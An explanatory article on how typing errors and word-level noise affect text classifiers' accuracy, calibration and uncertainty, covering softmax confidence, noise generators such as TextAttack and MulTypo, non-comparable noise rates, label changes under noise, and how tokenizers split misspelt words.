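# How typing errors and word noise affect text classifiers: accuracy, calibration and uncertainty

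## What a text classifier outputs and what counts as noisy input

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of several classes. Companies use classifiers to route support messages, filter spam and moderate posts. Most classifiers return a probability for every class along with the chosen class. Developers mostly train and test them on clean text, which is mostly not what customers write. Suppose a customer writes to a shop, "I was charged twice, please refund me", and the shop's classifier has three classes. The probabilities below are invented.

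| Message | Refund | Account access | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was charged twice, please refund me | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| I was chraged twice, please refund me | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| I was chraged twice, please refnd me | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.10 |

People have little trouble with any of these. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) reviews psychological research in which readers understood misspelt text without much effort and sometimes without noticing the errors. The invented classifier does worse. After one typo, it still picks the right class but gives it a lower probability. After two, it picks the wrong class and gives it a higher probability than the right class had after one.

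### From text to probabilities

A classifier first splits the text into words or fragments of words and turns each piece into a list of numbers. A neural network combines those lists into one raw score per class. A raw score can be any number, positive or negative, and means little by itself. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. With $k$ classes and raw scores $z_1, \ldots, z_k$, the probability of class $j$ is

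$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{l=1}^{k} e^{z_l}}$$

The clean message in the table has raw scores of 4.0 for refund and 1.5 and 0.5 for the other two classes. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 4.5 and 1.6, which add up to 60.7, so the probability of refund is 54.6 divided by 60.7, or 0.90. With two typos, the refund score falls to 0.7 and the account access score rises to 2.5. The same arithmetic then gives probabilities of 0.13 for refund and 0.77 for account access.

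Softmax probabilities always add up to one, so pure gibberish still gets a full set of probabilities across the ordinary classes unless the developer includes a class for unreadable messages. The curve also flattens near 0 and 1, where losing evidence can barely change the probability. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) gives an example in which two words point to the same answer. Deleting one might cut the log-odds (with two classes, the difference between the raw scores) from 4.5 to 2.8, but lower the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. A typo that ruins one of the words could have the same effect.

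The confidence of a prediction is the probability of the chosen class, which is 0.90, 0.67 and 0.77 for the predictions in the table. *Beveridge* (2026), which presents a family of openly downloadable classifiers, uses this definition. Other systems define confidence differently. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, found three formulas in the products they audited: the top probability itself, the top probability rescaled so that an even split between the classes scores zero, and a measure of how concentrated the distribution is. For probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043, Delaunay calculates 0.896, 0.844 and 0.632 respectively.

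Delaunay found that Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, switched from the concentration measure to the rescaled top probability between two releases. A team that accepted answers above 0.8 would have rejected that prediction before the update and accepted it afterwards, with no change in the model. For a fixed number of classes, the rescaled version ranks predictions in the same order as the top probability, but the concentration measure can rank them differently when there are more than two classes. Only the top probability can be read directly as a rate of correct answers.

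### The models

Much of the earlier research on noisy text tested fine-tuned encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa. Developers train these networks on large amounts of general text, then on labelled examples of one task. The labelled examples fix the set of classes, so adding a fourth class for the shop requires more training. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) examined whether the probabilities from BERT and RoBERTa match how often the models are right, when little was known about this.

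Generative language models, the kind behind chatbots, can classify text without extra training. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), Yu, Xie and colleagues compute the probability the model gives each candidate answer and apply softmax to the results. Delaunay also tried having the model write out its probabilities, or reason at length first. The choice of method matters because the option with the highest probability as a first word can differ from the answer the model would write, as Tang and Zheng point out in *Typed Decision Models* (2026).

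Typed decision models drew wide attention in September 2026, when TypeSafe released Jev. The caller sends a text, a question and a list of options described in words, and the model returns a probability for each option without generating text. AI Engineer's conference page *Jev CEO* (2026) describes a similar case to the shop's, in which Jev estimates whether a customer wants a refund, and ordinary code checks eligibility and applies the refund limit.

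Tang and Zheng read 28 papers from the first nine days after Jev's release and found no independent gain in accuracy from the typed output itself over reading label probabilities from a similar model. Such early evidence about one commercial model can't settle much. But the new models often use familiar networks. Laya, an openly downloadable typed model, uses encoders in the BERT line, and Together AI's Tev1 builds on the generative model Qwen3.5. Older findings about misspellings therefore probably carry over to many of the new models, though this is less certain for Jev, because TypeSafe has not published its design.

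### Noise, attacks, wrong labels and unfamiliar text

Input noise means unintended changes to the text a classifier reads. *A Catalog of Data Errors* (2026) sorts these changes by cause. A typo comes from pressing a wrong key, a misspelling from not knowing or misremembering the word, and a scanning error from a machine misreading a character. Typos are among the most common errors in user-written text, according to *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025).

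Researchers usually imitate these errors by altering characters or words at random, so the errors are commonly called "random noise". The name is imprecise, because real misspellings follow patterns, such as writing a word the way it sounds. The noise is random only in the sense that nobody chose the changes for their effect on the classifier.

*Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) describes an adversarial change as noise crafted to make the model predict wrongly. For example, Sperduti and Moreo report that people disguise words to get past spam filters and content moderation. You can't tell from the altered text alone whether a change was adversarial. In one of Brom and Weigang's examples, the request "open temperature" became "open temprature", a slip anyone could make. Laya classified the clean version as a weather query with a confidence of 0.9993,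 but classified the misspelt version as a request to play music.

A search program had found that typo by trying many and keeping the one that most lowered the probability of the original decision. In a test on 200 Portuguese requests, a single typo found this way changed a fine-tuned Laya's decision on 27.5% of them. Random typos in 10% of the words lowered the same model's accuracy from 97.3% to 94.4%. The first result counts changed decisions, while the second measures lost accuracy. Also, at 10% of words, many short requests probably contain no typo, while the search put one in every request. Even so, using the attack figure to predict the effect of ordinary typing would badly overstate the damage, and the random figure is a poor guide to what a determined spammer could do.

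*Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification* (2023) defines label noise as labels that disagree with the true expert label, and excludes distortions of the text. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, attribute it to annotators' mistakes and cheap automatic labelling. Wrong labels in the training data can teach a model the wrong answers. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that wrong labels in the data used to check a model change its measured accuracy but not its confidence.

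The size of that effect is easy to work out. Suppose a classifier is right on a share $A$ of messages, and each label has a chance $\epsilon$ of having been swapped for one of the other $k-1$ classes at random. A right prediction still counts as right if its label survived, and a wrong prediction counts as right if the swap happened to land on it:

$$\text{measured accuracy} = A(1-\epsilon) + (1-A)\,\frac{\epsilon}{k-1}$$

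If a classifier's true accuracy on ten classes is 90% and 5% of the test labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is 85.6%. An average confidence of 0.90, which matches the true accuracy, then looks too high by more than four percentage points, a bigger gap than the accuracy Laya lost to random typos. Label errors can therefore be mistaken for an effect of noisy input. Comparing clean and misspelt copies of the same test set removes most of this problem, since both copies share the wrong labels.

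A message can be unfamiliar to a classifier without containing any mistakes, in which case a spelling corrector won't help. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) report in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* that classifiers transfer poorly between experts' film reviews and the longer reviews that ordinary film-goers write. Brom and Weigang gave Jev the same requests in US English and 51 other language versions. Its accuracy was 0.3 to 9.4 points lower in the other versions than in US English, with Javanese, Swahili, Khmer and Welsh among the worst.

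The distinction between noise and ordinary language is not always clear. Yu and colleagues include "ecole" for "école" among their French test cases, but many French speakers habitually type the word without the accent. Sperduti and Moreo note that sociolinguists would call such spellings variation and object to the word "error".

Typing noise, attacks and unfamiliar text have something in common that label noise lacks: they make the texts a classifier meets in use differ from the texts it learned from. The general name for this is distribution shift. If $P_{\text{train}}(x)$ is the chance of meeting text $x$ in the training data and $P_{\text{test}}(x)$ the chance of meeting it in use, the inputs have shifted when

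$$P_{\text{train}}(x) \neq P_{\text{test}}(x)$$

Li and colleagues include adversarial edits and changes of subject or genre in this definition, and ordinary typos fit it too. A misspelling such as "chraged" is rare or absent in a clean training set but appears in real emails. Wrong labels don't change the texts, so they don't count as noisy input.

Tests with artificial noise usually assume that the noise doesn't change a text's correct label. This is mostly true, but Wang and colleagues cite a study in which a significant portion of altered texts had a different correct label, or one that people couldn't agree on. For example, one wrong letter turns "I did not get my refund" into "I did now get my refund", and a classifier that changes its answer there is correct. Delaunay's typo generator leaves words like "not" and "never" unchanged for this reason.

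### Three questions to ask separately

Anyone who relies on a classifier for messy text needs to know how noise affects its accuracy, calibration and uncertainty quality. Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that predictions made at 0.90 confidence are right nine times in ten. Its uncertainty quality is good if wrong predictions tend to get lower confidence than right ones.

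Suppose the shop lets software handle any message classified with a confidence above 0.75 and sends the rest to an employee. The message with one typo was classified correctly at 0.67, so an employee checks it unnecessarily. The message with two typos was classified wrongly at 0.77, so the software handles it and no employee catches the error.

A classifier can be well calibrated even if its confidence isn't useful for finding errors. For example, a classifier that gives every message a confidence of 0.80 and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. A poorly calibrated classifier can still have confidence scores that separate right answers from wrong ones. If a classifier is right 95% of the time and gives 0.60 to every right answer and 0.55 to every wrong one, a threshold between the two scores catches every mistake, but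 its confidence is far too low.

High accuracy on clean text doesn't guarantee that a classifier will handle typos well. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares 41 generative models on short user requests. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest accuracy on clean text, 71.8%, but lost nearly nine times as much accuracy to typos as the related model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

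Noise can lower a model's accuracy without worsening its calibration. Yu and colleagues tested six generative models on French text at two strengths of noise. At the higher strength, they altered about 10% of words in the tests of typos and missing accents, and about 5% in the test of missing apostrophes. All six models lost accuracy at each step, by as much as 1.8 points in total. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, followed no consistent trend. For Qwen3-14B, it went from 6.5 points on clean text to 6.0 at the higher strength, while accuracy fell from 78.4% to 77.1%. This improvement in calibration is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that calibration worsened as accuracy fell.

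Uncertainty quality can get worse even when calibration does not, and the evidence here comes from a change of language. Brom and Weigang cite a study by Fadli and colleagues that tested Jev on Indonesian regional languages. The calibration error did not grow, but the model's ranking of its own errors got worse, so a team that monitored only calibration would have missed the problem.

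## Types of character and word noise and how they are measured

How much noise harms a classifier depends on which errors a researcher adds to the text and how many. The table shows the usual operations, mostly applied to the message from the customer whom the shop charged twice.

| Operation | Example |
|---|---|
| Insert a character | please refubnd me |
| Delete a character | please refnd me |
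| Replace a character with a keyboard neighbour | please refumd me |
| Swap two adjacent characters | I was chraged twice |
| Repeat a character | please refuund me |
| Use a common misspelling | I never recieved it |
| Change the case | please REFUND me |
| Drop an accent | cafe (for café) |
| Drop punctuation | I was charged twice please refund me |
| Misread a character when scanning | p1ease refund me |
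| Delete a word | I was twice, please refund me |
| Repeat a word | I was charged charged twice |
| Reorder words | I charged was twice |
| Replace a word with a synonym | I was billed twice |

*Benchmarking Popular Classification Models' Robustness to Random and Targeted Corruptions* (2020) separates typing slips from errors in which the writer uses the wrong word. A typing slip usually produces a string that isn't a word. Writing "brake" for "break" produces a real word, so a simple spelling checker won't flag it.

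Scanning errors depend on what characters look like rather than where they sit on a keyboard. Hassan, Wong and Woh (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, give the example "C0vid-l9", with a zero for the letter O and a lowercase L for the digit 1. Half of the errors their generator produces are substitutions, a quarter are deletions and a quarter are insertions. They acknowledge that it doesn't imitate some problems in real scanned documents, such as words that run together because of the page layout.

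People often leave out accents, capitals and punctuation on purpose. *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts* (Náplava, Popel and colleagues, 2021) introduces a noise generator called KaziText. It can strip accents from a whole sentence, since many Czechs type without them, or only from scattered letters. It also adds and removes spaces and changes word endings.

Researchers often test synonym replacement alongside typos, although it isn't really noise, since a synonym is not an error. *FLUKE* (2025) gives some reason to test both. It found that valid rewordings exposed failures more often, on average, than corrupted spelling did. The exceptions were tasks where spelling or capitals matter directly, such as finding names in a text.

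### The perturbation set of Moradi and Samwald

Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, define seven operations on characters and seven on words. For most character edits, their program picks a random word and then a random position in it. It never inserts, deletes or repeats a letter at the first or last position, and it inserts or deletes letters only in words of at least three letters. It replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key. The case operation switches the case of either the first letter or the whole word. To add common misspellings, the program replaces words that appear on a Wikipedia list with their listed misspellings.

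The word operations delete or repeat a random word, shuffle a few consecutive words, or insert synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Two more change the tense of a verb or make it disagree with its subject. The last adds or removes a negation, and the researchers want the model to change its answer if this changes the meaning. The tester sets the maximum number of edits per text, from one to four.

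### The TextAttack generators

*TextAttack* (2020) presents a software library for attacking language models and creating extra training examples. Its text generators are for creating these examples and were not meant to imitate users. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023) used four of them as test noise in *Transferable Post-hoc Calibration on Pretrained Transformers in Noisy Text Classification*.

The generators share one procedure, which TextAttack's *Augmenter Class* sets out in code. The program calculates how many words to change by multiplying the number of words in the text by the chosen rate and rounding down, but it always tries to change at least one. It lists the edits that its rules allow, picks one at random, and repeats this until it has changed enough words. By default, it can't change the same word twice in one run, and it skips stopwords, which are common function words such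 as "the" and "of".

TextAttack defines the four generators as follows:

- **CharSwap** swaps two adjacent letters, substitutes a random letter, deletes a letter or inserts a random one. It ignores the keyboard, and the new letter can be a capital, so "care" can become "caFe".
- **WordNet** replaces words with synonyms from the database of that name.
- **Embedding** represents words as lists of numbers, arranged so that words with similar meanings are close together. It considers up to 50 close neighbours of a word and keeps those with a similarity of at least 0.8, where 1 is the maximum.
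- **EDA**, short for Easy Data Augmentation, replaces words with synonyms, inserts synonyms, deletes words or exchanges two words anywhere in the text. In a single run, each new text gets only one of these four treatments.

TextAttack applies the stopword rule only to operations that replace one word with another, so the rule doesn't cover word deletion. "Not" is on the stopword list, so CharSwap, WordNet and Embedding don't change it, but EDA can delete it.

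The synonyms can be poor. In one tweet that Zhang and colleagues print, WordNet replaced "sorry" with "no-count", and Embedding replaced "snap" with "snapshot". The supposedly clean tweet also contained a natural error, "ill" for "I'll", which WordNet made worse by replacing it with "badly", a synonym of the adverb "ill" (as in "ill prepared").

### MulTypo

MulTypo, the generator from *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, imitates typing on a physical keyboard in 12 languages. It works in these steps:

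1. Multiply the number of words by the chosen typo rate and round to the nearest whole number. This is the number of typos to add.
2. Pick a word, with a probability proportional to the square root of its length. "Charged" is therefore about 1.9 times as likely to get a typo as "me", although it is 3.5 times as long. Skip one-letter words and anything containing a number, whether in digits or in words.
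3. Pick a position in the word. The first letter has a weight of 0, the second 0.1 and the last 0.2, with the others evenly spaced between. In "charged", the last letter has a 22% chance and the second 11%.
4. Pick an error. Insertion has a probability of 15.25%, and replacement, deletion and transposition (a swap) have 28.25% each. Replacements come from the key immediately to the left or right.
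5. Check that the edit is valid and has changed the word, then halve the word's weight, so that typos spread across the text. Repeat until there are enough.

MulTypo only transposes letters typed with different hands, because such swaps tend to happen when one hand gets ahead of the other. It could turn "charged" into "cahrged", but not into "chraged", since a standard typist uses the left hand for both "a" and "r". CharSwap could produce either typo, as could Moradi and Samwald's program.

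The paper checks MulTypo's realism against human judgement and against human errors. In the first test, at least 15 people per language judged whether the typos in 30 sentences looked natural. MulTypo produced the typos in half of the sentences, and a simpler program that uses the same four operations but doesn't take the keyboard layout into account produced the rest. English raters accepted an average of 10.0 of MulTypo's 15 sentences and 4.8 of the simpler program's. MulTypo did significantly better in all of the 12 languages except Arabic. But the raters saw no real typos, so it's unclear how close 10 out of 15 is to the score human errors would get.

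The second test used errors from Wikipedia's edit history. The researchers inserted these into test questions and compared the scores of one language model, Gemma 3 4B, with its scores under MulTypo. The model scored higher with MulTypo's typos than with the Wikipedia errors in 13 of 15 comparisons, so MulTypo seems to be milder than real errors, at least for this model. This may be partly because some of the Wikipedia edits replace a word with one of a different meaning, which is not a typo. The model often scored higher with MulTypo's typos than with the simpler program's too, so the results don't really support the researchers' conclusion that MulTypo's effect generally lies between those of the simpler program and the Wikipedia errors.

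MulTypo also does not cover typing on phones. Touchscreens produce different errors from physical keyboards, and automatic correction then alters those errors. The omission is serious for anyone whose customers mostly write on phones.

### Why noise rates are not comparable

One paper's 10% noise can be several times as heavy as another's. Suppose a program alters each character independently with probability $p$. A word of $\ell$ characters stays intact only if every character does, so the probability $q$ that it contains at least one error is

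$$q = 1-(1-p)^{\ell}$$

With 5% of characters altered, this is $1 - 0.95^5$ for a five-letter word, or about 23%. With 10% altered, it is about 41%.

| Share of characters altered | 3-letter word | 5-letter word | 8-letter word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 5% | 8% |
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 34% |
| 10% | 27% | 41% | 57% |

The gap is wider for whole messages. The shop's message has 30 letters in seven words. If a program alters 5% of letters, the message has a 21% chance of staying intact ($0.95^{30}$), compared with 70% if it alters 5% of words ($0.95^7$). For words of $\ell$ letters, a word rate $q$ corresponds to a character rate $p = 1-(1-q)^{1/\ell}$. Altering 10% of five-letter words therefore requires a character rate of about 2.1%.

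These conversions assume independent edits, but software often works differently. Augmenty, another library for altering text, goes through a word's characters and stops after the first swap. It never starts a swap at the last character, so a 5% setting affects about 19% of five-letter words instead of 23%.

In short texts, rounding can make the actual noise rate differ from the one set. At a rate of 10%, TextAttack changes one word in a four-word message, or 25% of the words, while MulTypo changes nothing. In a 19-word message, TextAttack still changes one word and MulTypo adds two typos. MulTypo's rate is the number of typos per word, not the share of words altered. At a rate of 70%, some words will have two typos, so fewer than 70% of words will contain a typo.

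Moradi and Samwald count edits per text, so the same setting adds proportionally more noise to a short question than to a long film review. *Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020) similarly sets a maximum number of typos per sentence.

It is sometimes unclear whether an error rate applies to words or to characters. Hassan and colleagues set the probability of a scanning error at 0.15 divided by the square root of the word's length, which gives 7.5% for a four-letter word and 5% for a nine-letter word. If the program applies this probability once per word, longer words are less likely to contain an error. If it applies it to every character, longer words are more likely to contain one, with a chance of 27% for four letters and 37% for nine.

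A nominal noise rate can be misleading. Zhang and colleagues print one 16-word tweet at five levels of CharSwap noise, labelled 10% to 50%. At 50%, only six words (38%) differ from the original, but these are all the words that aren't stopwords, and most contain several errors. "Confident", for example, has become "clonDdiet". Starting from the original, the tweet gains 1, 3, 4, 6 and 6 edits from one level to the next. TextAttack's rounding would produce exactly these numbers if the researchers had started each level from the output of the previous one. In that case, the "50%" tweet has been through 20 edits, and a model that misclassifies it was given something close to gibberish.

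The effect of typos also depends on which words contain them. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, a single typo in the word that most influenced BERT lowered its accuracy by 24 points, while a typo in the least influential word lowered it by about one point. TextAttack's rule about stopwords concentrates errors in the words that carry the meaning, so its noise is probably more damaging than the same number of typos spread over all words.

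Náplava and colleagues collected error rates from hand-corrected texts. The share of words and punctuation marks needing correction was 4.7% for native English-speaking students, 6.6% to 11.7% for learners of English, and 15.6% in Czech web discussions. These figures include grammar and punctuation as well as spelling, so tests with typos in 40% or 70% of words contain far more errors than most people make. Such tests can show where a model fails, but not much about how it performs in ordinary use.

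A fixed rate also gives every text about the same amount of noise, but some people write more carefully than others. KaziText instead measures how much error rates vary between sentences and draws a different rate for each sentence. This could matter for a classifier that works well on texts with one typo but not on texts with four.

### When noise changes the right answer

Changes to whole words can alter a text's correct label, as the slip from "not" to "now" did. Deleting "not" from "The plot is not bad" turns mild praise into criticism, and calling a hotel "cheap" instead of "inexpensive" can do the same. If a test keeps the old label after such a change, it counts the correct prediction as an error and the outdated one as correct.

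Moradi and Samwald had three annotators check the texts altered by deletion, negation and synonym replacement. The annotators corrected the label where the meaning had changed and threw out texts that no longer made sense. This took about a minute per text, so they stopped at 200 usable texts per dataset.

The researchers also had 20 participants compare altered texts with the originals. For the operations expected to be harmless, which included all the character edits, 94% of the altered texts were understandable and had the same meaning as the originals. Each of these texts had only one to three edits, so the figure doesn't apply to a tweet with 20 edits.

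The results were much worse for word deletion, synonyms, negation and reordering:

| Judgement | Share of texts |
|---|---|
| Meaningful, and the label still fits | 39% |
| Meaningful, but the label should change | 12% |
| No longer meaningful | 49% |

Of the 51 texts that still made sense, 12 needed a new label, so a classifier that understood all 51 perfectly would score only about 76% against the old labels. The score would probably be higher for accidental noise, since this sample included negations, which are meant to change the meaning. Still, a test with word-level noise is a poor measure of how many mistakes a model makes if nobody has rechecked the labels.

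Moradi and Samwald treated reordering as risky in their user study but didn't screen the reordered texts in their accuracy tests. Some of the accuracy loss they measured under reordering may therefore come from flaws in the reordered texts rather than in the models.

Checking only the apparent failures takes less work. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, tested models that answer questions about a passage by replacing the passages with later versions from Wikipedia's edit history. They took 210 cases in which at least one model had answered correctly before the edit and wrongly after it. Two annotators, with a third to settle disagreements, found that people could still find the right answer in 86% of these cases, so the other 14% weren't fair tests. This method misses cases where the edit changed the right answer and the model is marked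 correct for giving the old one.

In *NLPerturbator* (2024), which covers models that write code, people judged whether each altered request was natural and contained the intended change, and rewrote the ones that failed. Sun and colleagues gave ten people three seconds per sentence to spot typos. When each sentence had one typo, they noticed 16 to 20% of them. But people can overlook a typo that changes the meaning and notice one that doesn't, so this test can't replace checking whether the label is still correct.

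Researchers can also ask a language model to write the noisy versions. *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026) gives the model instructions to keep the original meaning and delete only unimportant words such as "the". This should avoid the worst changes in meaning, but someone still has to check whether the model followed them.

### Synthetic and natural errors

The most realistic test uses text containing errors that people actually made, along with a corrected copy for comparison. This takes a lot of work because someone has to correct and label every text. One compromise is to collect real misspellings and insert them into clean text, as *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) does, although the number and position of the errors are then artificial. KaziText measures how often each type of error occurs in corrected texts and generates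 new errors at the same frequencies.

It isn't obvious how much this realism matters. Náplava and colleagues found that the amount of noise mattered far more than the mix of error types for tasks such as translation and finding names. If that also holds for classifiers, random typos at a realistic rate may be good enough for estimating an average loss. But capitals were crucial for finding names, and punctuation errors consistently hurt translation.

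The comparisons with MulTypo give a similar result for one task close to text classification, which is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At typo rates of 10% and 40%, Gemma's accuracy with MulTypo's errors was within two points of its accuracy with the Wikipedia errors. In a separate test of Qwen3-4B, keyboard realism made no significant difference on this task. It mattered much more for mathematics, where Gemma scored 38.8% with MulTypo's errors and 16.4% with the Wikipedia errors at a typo rate of 70%.

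Two older studies give conflicting results on whether common human misspellings do more damage than random slips. Moradi and Samwald found that misspellings were the most damaging character-level change for BERT. They lowered its question classification score by about 32 points, compared with 12 to 14 for the other changes. Sun and colleagues found that hitting the wrong key did more damage than common misspellings. The two studies chose and counted their errors differently, so neither result is conclusive.

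*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), which compares six kinds of noise in generative models, reports that two kinds may disrupt different parts of a model even when they have similar effects on its output. A repair that works for one kind could therefore fail for the other.

Training on synthetic noise can also make models more robust to natural noise. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* reports this for translation, and Wu and colleagues found the same for question answering, where synthetic noise sometimes helped more than training on natural edits. These results show that the two kinds of noise have something in common, but not that a model's score on one predicts its score on the other. Wu and colleagues call for more research on the relationship. Many of the natural edits they used, which came from Wikipedia, were improvements or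 additions to the text rather than errors.

Náplava and colleagues come closest to a direct test of whether results on synthetic noise hold for real errors. They compared three versions of a Czech-to-English translation system: one trained on clean text, the same system with a grammar corrector applied first, and one trained partly on errors generated by KaziText. On synthetic noise, the version trained on errors did best and the plain one worst. The order was the same on 2,223 real sentences from users of a translation website. This is encouraging, but it covers only three systems and one task, and none of these studies made the same comparison for a range of text classifiers. If a company has a few hundred misspelt messages from its own customers, those are probably a more reliable test than errors from any generator.

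## Why a misspelt word can change a prediction

### One word through a tokenizer

BERT reads text as pieces from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 entries and has no direct access to the letters in a word. Its subword tokenizer, the component that produces these pieces, divides the text at the spaces and looks up each word in the vocabulary. A common word like "nature" has its own entry, and BERT has learned a vector for it, a list of numbers reflecting how people use the word. If a word has no entry, the tokenizer takes the longest entry that matches the start of the word, then the longest that matches the start of what remains, until nothing is left.

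In *Noisy Text Data*, Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020) simulated typing errors in a film review that praises "something rather beautiful about human nature". They replaced random characters with neighbouring ones on the keyboard, which changed four words in the passage.

| Original | Misspelt | Pieces BERT receives |
|---|---|---|
| its | 8ts | 8 + ts |
| and | abd | abd |
| rather | rathee | rat + hee |
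| nature | natuee | nat + ue + e |

The vocabulary has no entry for "natuee", so the vector for "nature" never enters the network. BERT instead gets vectors for "nat", "ue" and "e", which it learned from unrelated words containing those pieces. The passage also grows from 13 pieces to 17, which moves the later words to new positions. "Abd" isn't split because it has its own entry, perhaps from Arabic names, but BERT still gets the wrong vector where "and" should be.

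Splitting a word isn't always harmful. The tokenizer splits the correctly spelt "communicates" into "communicate" and "s", which keeps the meaning. Sun and colleagues found that inserting a letter did the least damage of the typos they tried, and they suggest this is because the pieces often stay much the same. For example, "robustnesss" becomes "robust", "ness" and "s". But changing the last letter of "inspire" to make "inspird" produces "ins", "pi" and "rd", which no longer resemble the original word.

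Giving BERT whole words doesn't solve the problem, because every word outside the vocabulary then gets the same "unknown" vector. When Kumar and colleagues tried this on a sentence-similarity test, BERT's score fell from 0.89 to 0.69 even on clean text. They hadn't retrained BERT for whole-word input, though, which probably explains part of the drop.

*Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) comes closer to separating the effect of the split from the effect of the lost vector. It compares two small language models with the same tokenizer, so a typo breaks a word into the same pieces in both. One model learns each piece's vector independently. The other builds the vectors from the bytes that encode the characters, so pieces with similar spelling get similar vectors. In a test on 110 pairs of clean and misspelt prompts, typos changed the second model's predictions less often. This small test suggests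 that losing the familiar vector does harm beyond the split itself.

### Destroyed and unused evidence

Some noise destroys evidence of what the writer meant. When "not" becomes "now" in "I did not get my refund", nobody can tell from the altered sentence alone what the customer meant. Other noise, such as "chraged" for "charged", leaves evidence that any reader can understand, but the model fails to use it.

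One way to separate the two is to compare a classifier with the best possible reader of the same texts. If $A$ is the classifier's accuracy and $B$ is the reader's, then

$$\text{loss from unused evidence} = (A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{noisy}}) - (B_{\text{clean}} - B_{\text{noisy}})$$

Suppose typos lower the classifier's accuracy from 92% to 80%, and a human reader's from 95% to 93%. About two of the classifier's twelve lost points then come from evidence the typos destroyed, and the other ten from evidence that was still in the text but that the classifier failed to use. A better model or a spelling corrector could recover those ten points, but not the other two.

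Researchers use human readers as an imperfect test of whether an edit destroys the evidence for a text's label. Moradi and Samwald's participants understood nearly all the texts with harmless-looking edits, including typos, so a few typos per text seem to destroy little of that evidence. Deleting words is more likely to destroy it.

Models can lose about as much from a misspelt word as from a missing one. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) tested nine models that turn sentences into vectors so that software can compare their meanings. With 10% of words deleted, the models kept 87% to 89% of their score on a sentence similarity test. With 10% of characters replaced at random, which misspells far more than 10% of words, they kept 51% to 63%.

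These rates aren't comparable, because altering 10% of characters damages about 41% of five-letter words. But the researchers also found that when they deleted a share $r$ of the words, the models kept roughly $e^{-1.5r}$ of their score. For $r = 0.41$, this gives 54%, which is within the range for character noise. By this rough estimate, misspelling a word lowered the models' scores almost as much as deleting it, even though a person could probably read most of the misspelt words.

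Much of this effect comes from how the tokenizer splits a misspelt word into tokens, the pieces of text a model reads. At the 10% rate, altering one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting one word changed only 1.0 to 1.7. For the same number of changed tokens, however, editing a word moved the sentence's vector about three times as far as editing characters. The tokens of a misspelt word therefore seem to keep some of its meaning, but a typo causes disruption by changing more of them.

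### What models recover from scrambled words

Most people can read "I was cahrged tiwce, plesae rfenud me" without much trouble, so scrambling the middle letters of words seems to preserve most of the evidence of what a message means. Two studies from 2025 examine how much of that evidence models can use.

Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, measured how often scrambling makes two English words indistinguishable, as it does with "form" and "from". They kept the first and last letters of each word in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts, and put the middle letters in alphabetical order. Only 1,372 of about 1.09 million distinct words, or about one in 800, ended up identical to another word. These words make up a larger share of running text, because they include common ones such as "from" and "there".

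The rest of the sentence usually makes clear which word the writer meant. The researchers hid the ambiguous word in 2.55 million sentences and compared the scores BERT gave to the possible originals. BERT scored the right one highest 96.6% of the time. It was less accurate for words that occur in similar contexts, and was right only 39% of the time for "spectre", which scrambles to the same form as "sceptre". The rest of each sentence was clean, so the test shows how much context helps under the best conditions.

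In one experiment, researchers trained small versions of BERT from scratch, one on clean Wikipedia text and one on text with the middle letters of each word sorted alphabetically. After equal training, the first model averaged 0.712 on a set of language tasks and the second averaged 0.675. With four times as much training, the second model reached 0.709. A third model, trained on text with all the letters of each word sorted, reached only 0.694 however long it trained. The order of the middle letters therefore seems to matter little for most of these tasks, although the clean model might also have improved with longer training.

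This doesn't mean that an ordinary BERT can read scrambled words. Sorting always turns "people" into "pelope", so the model can learn "pelope" as a new word. Typing errors vary more. The same person might type "poeple" once and "peolpe" another time, and a model trained on clean text may have seen neither.

In *Word Form Matters*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied models without this special training. They gave three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters, sentences with one long word scrambled, such as "relatinioshp" for "relationship". At each layer, they compared the model's internal vector for the scrambled word with its vector for the original. They also replaced some or all of the surrounding words with underscores to see how much the models relied on context.

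With a quarter of the middle letters scrambled, the two vectors were almost the same by the final layer. With all of them scrambled, the similarity reached only about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Removing context made almost no difference, though the similarity dropped slightly when none was left. These models seem to rebuild a word mainly from its own pieces, whereas human readers rely more on context as the spelling gets worse.

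This is a bit surprising, because in the BERT experiment context was nearly always enough to choose between two candidates. But Llama processes text from left to right, so its vector for a word can't draw on anything later in the sentence, whereas BERT uses context from both sides. The test also covered only English words of at least ten letters, which provide more letters to identify the word by than "refnd" does.

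Context can also help a classifier that doesn't recover the misspelt word. In "I was charged twice, please refnd me", the words "charged twice" already suggest a refund, and they may be enough for the model to classify the message correctly without "refnd".

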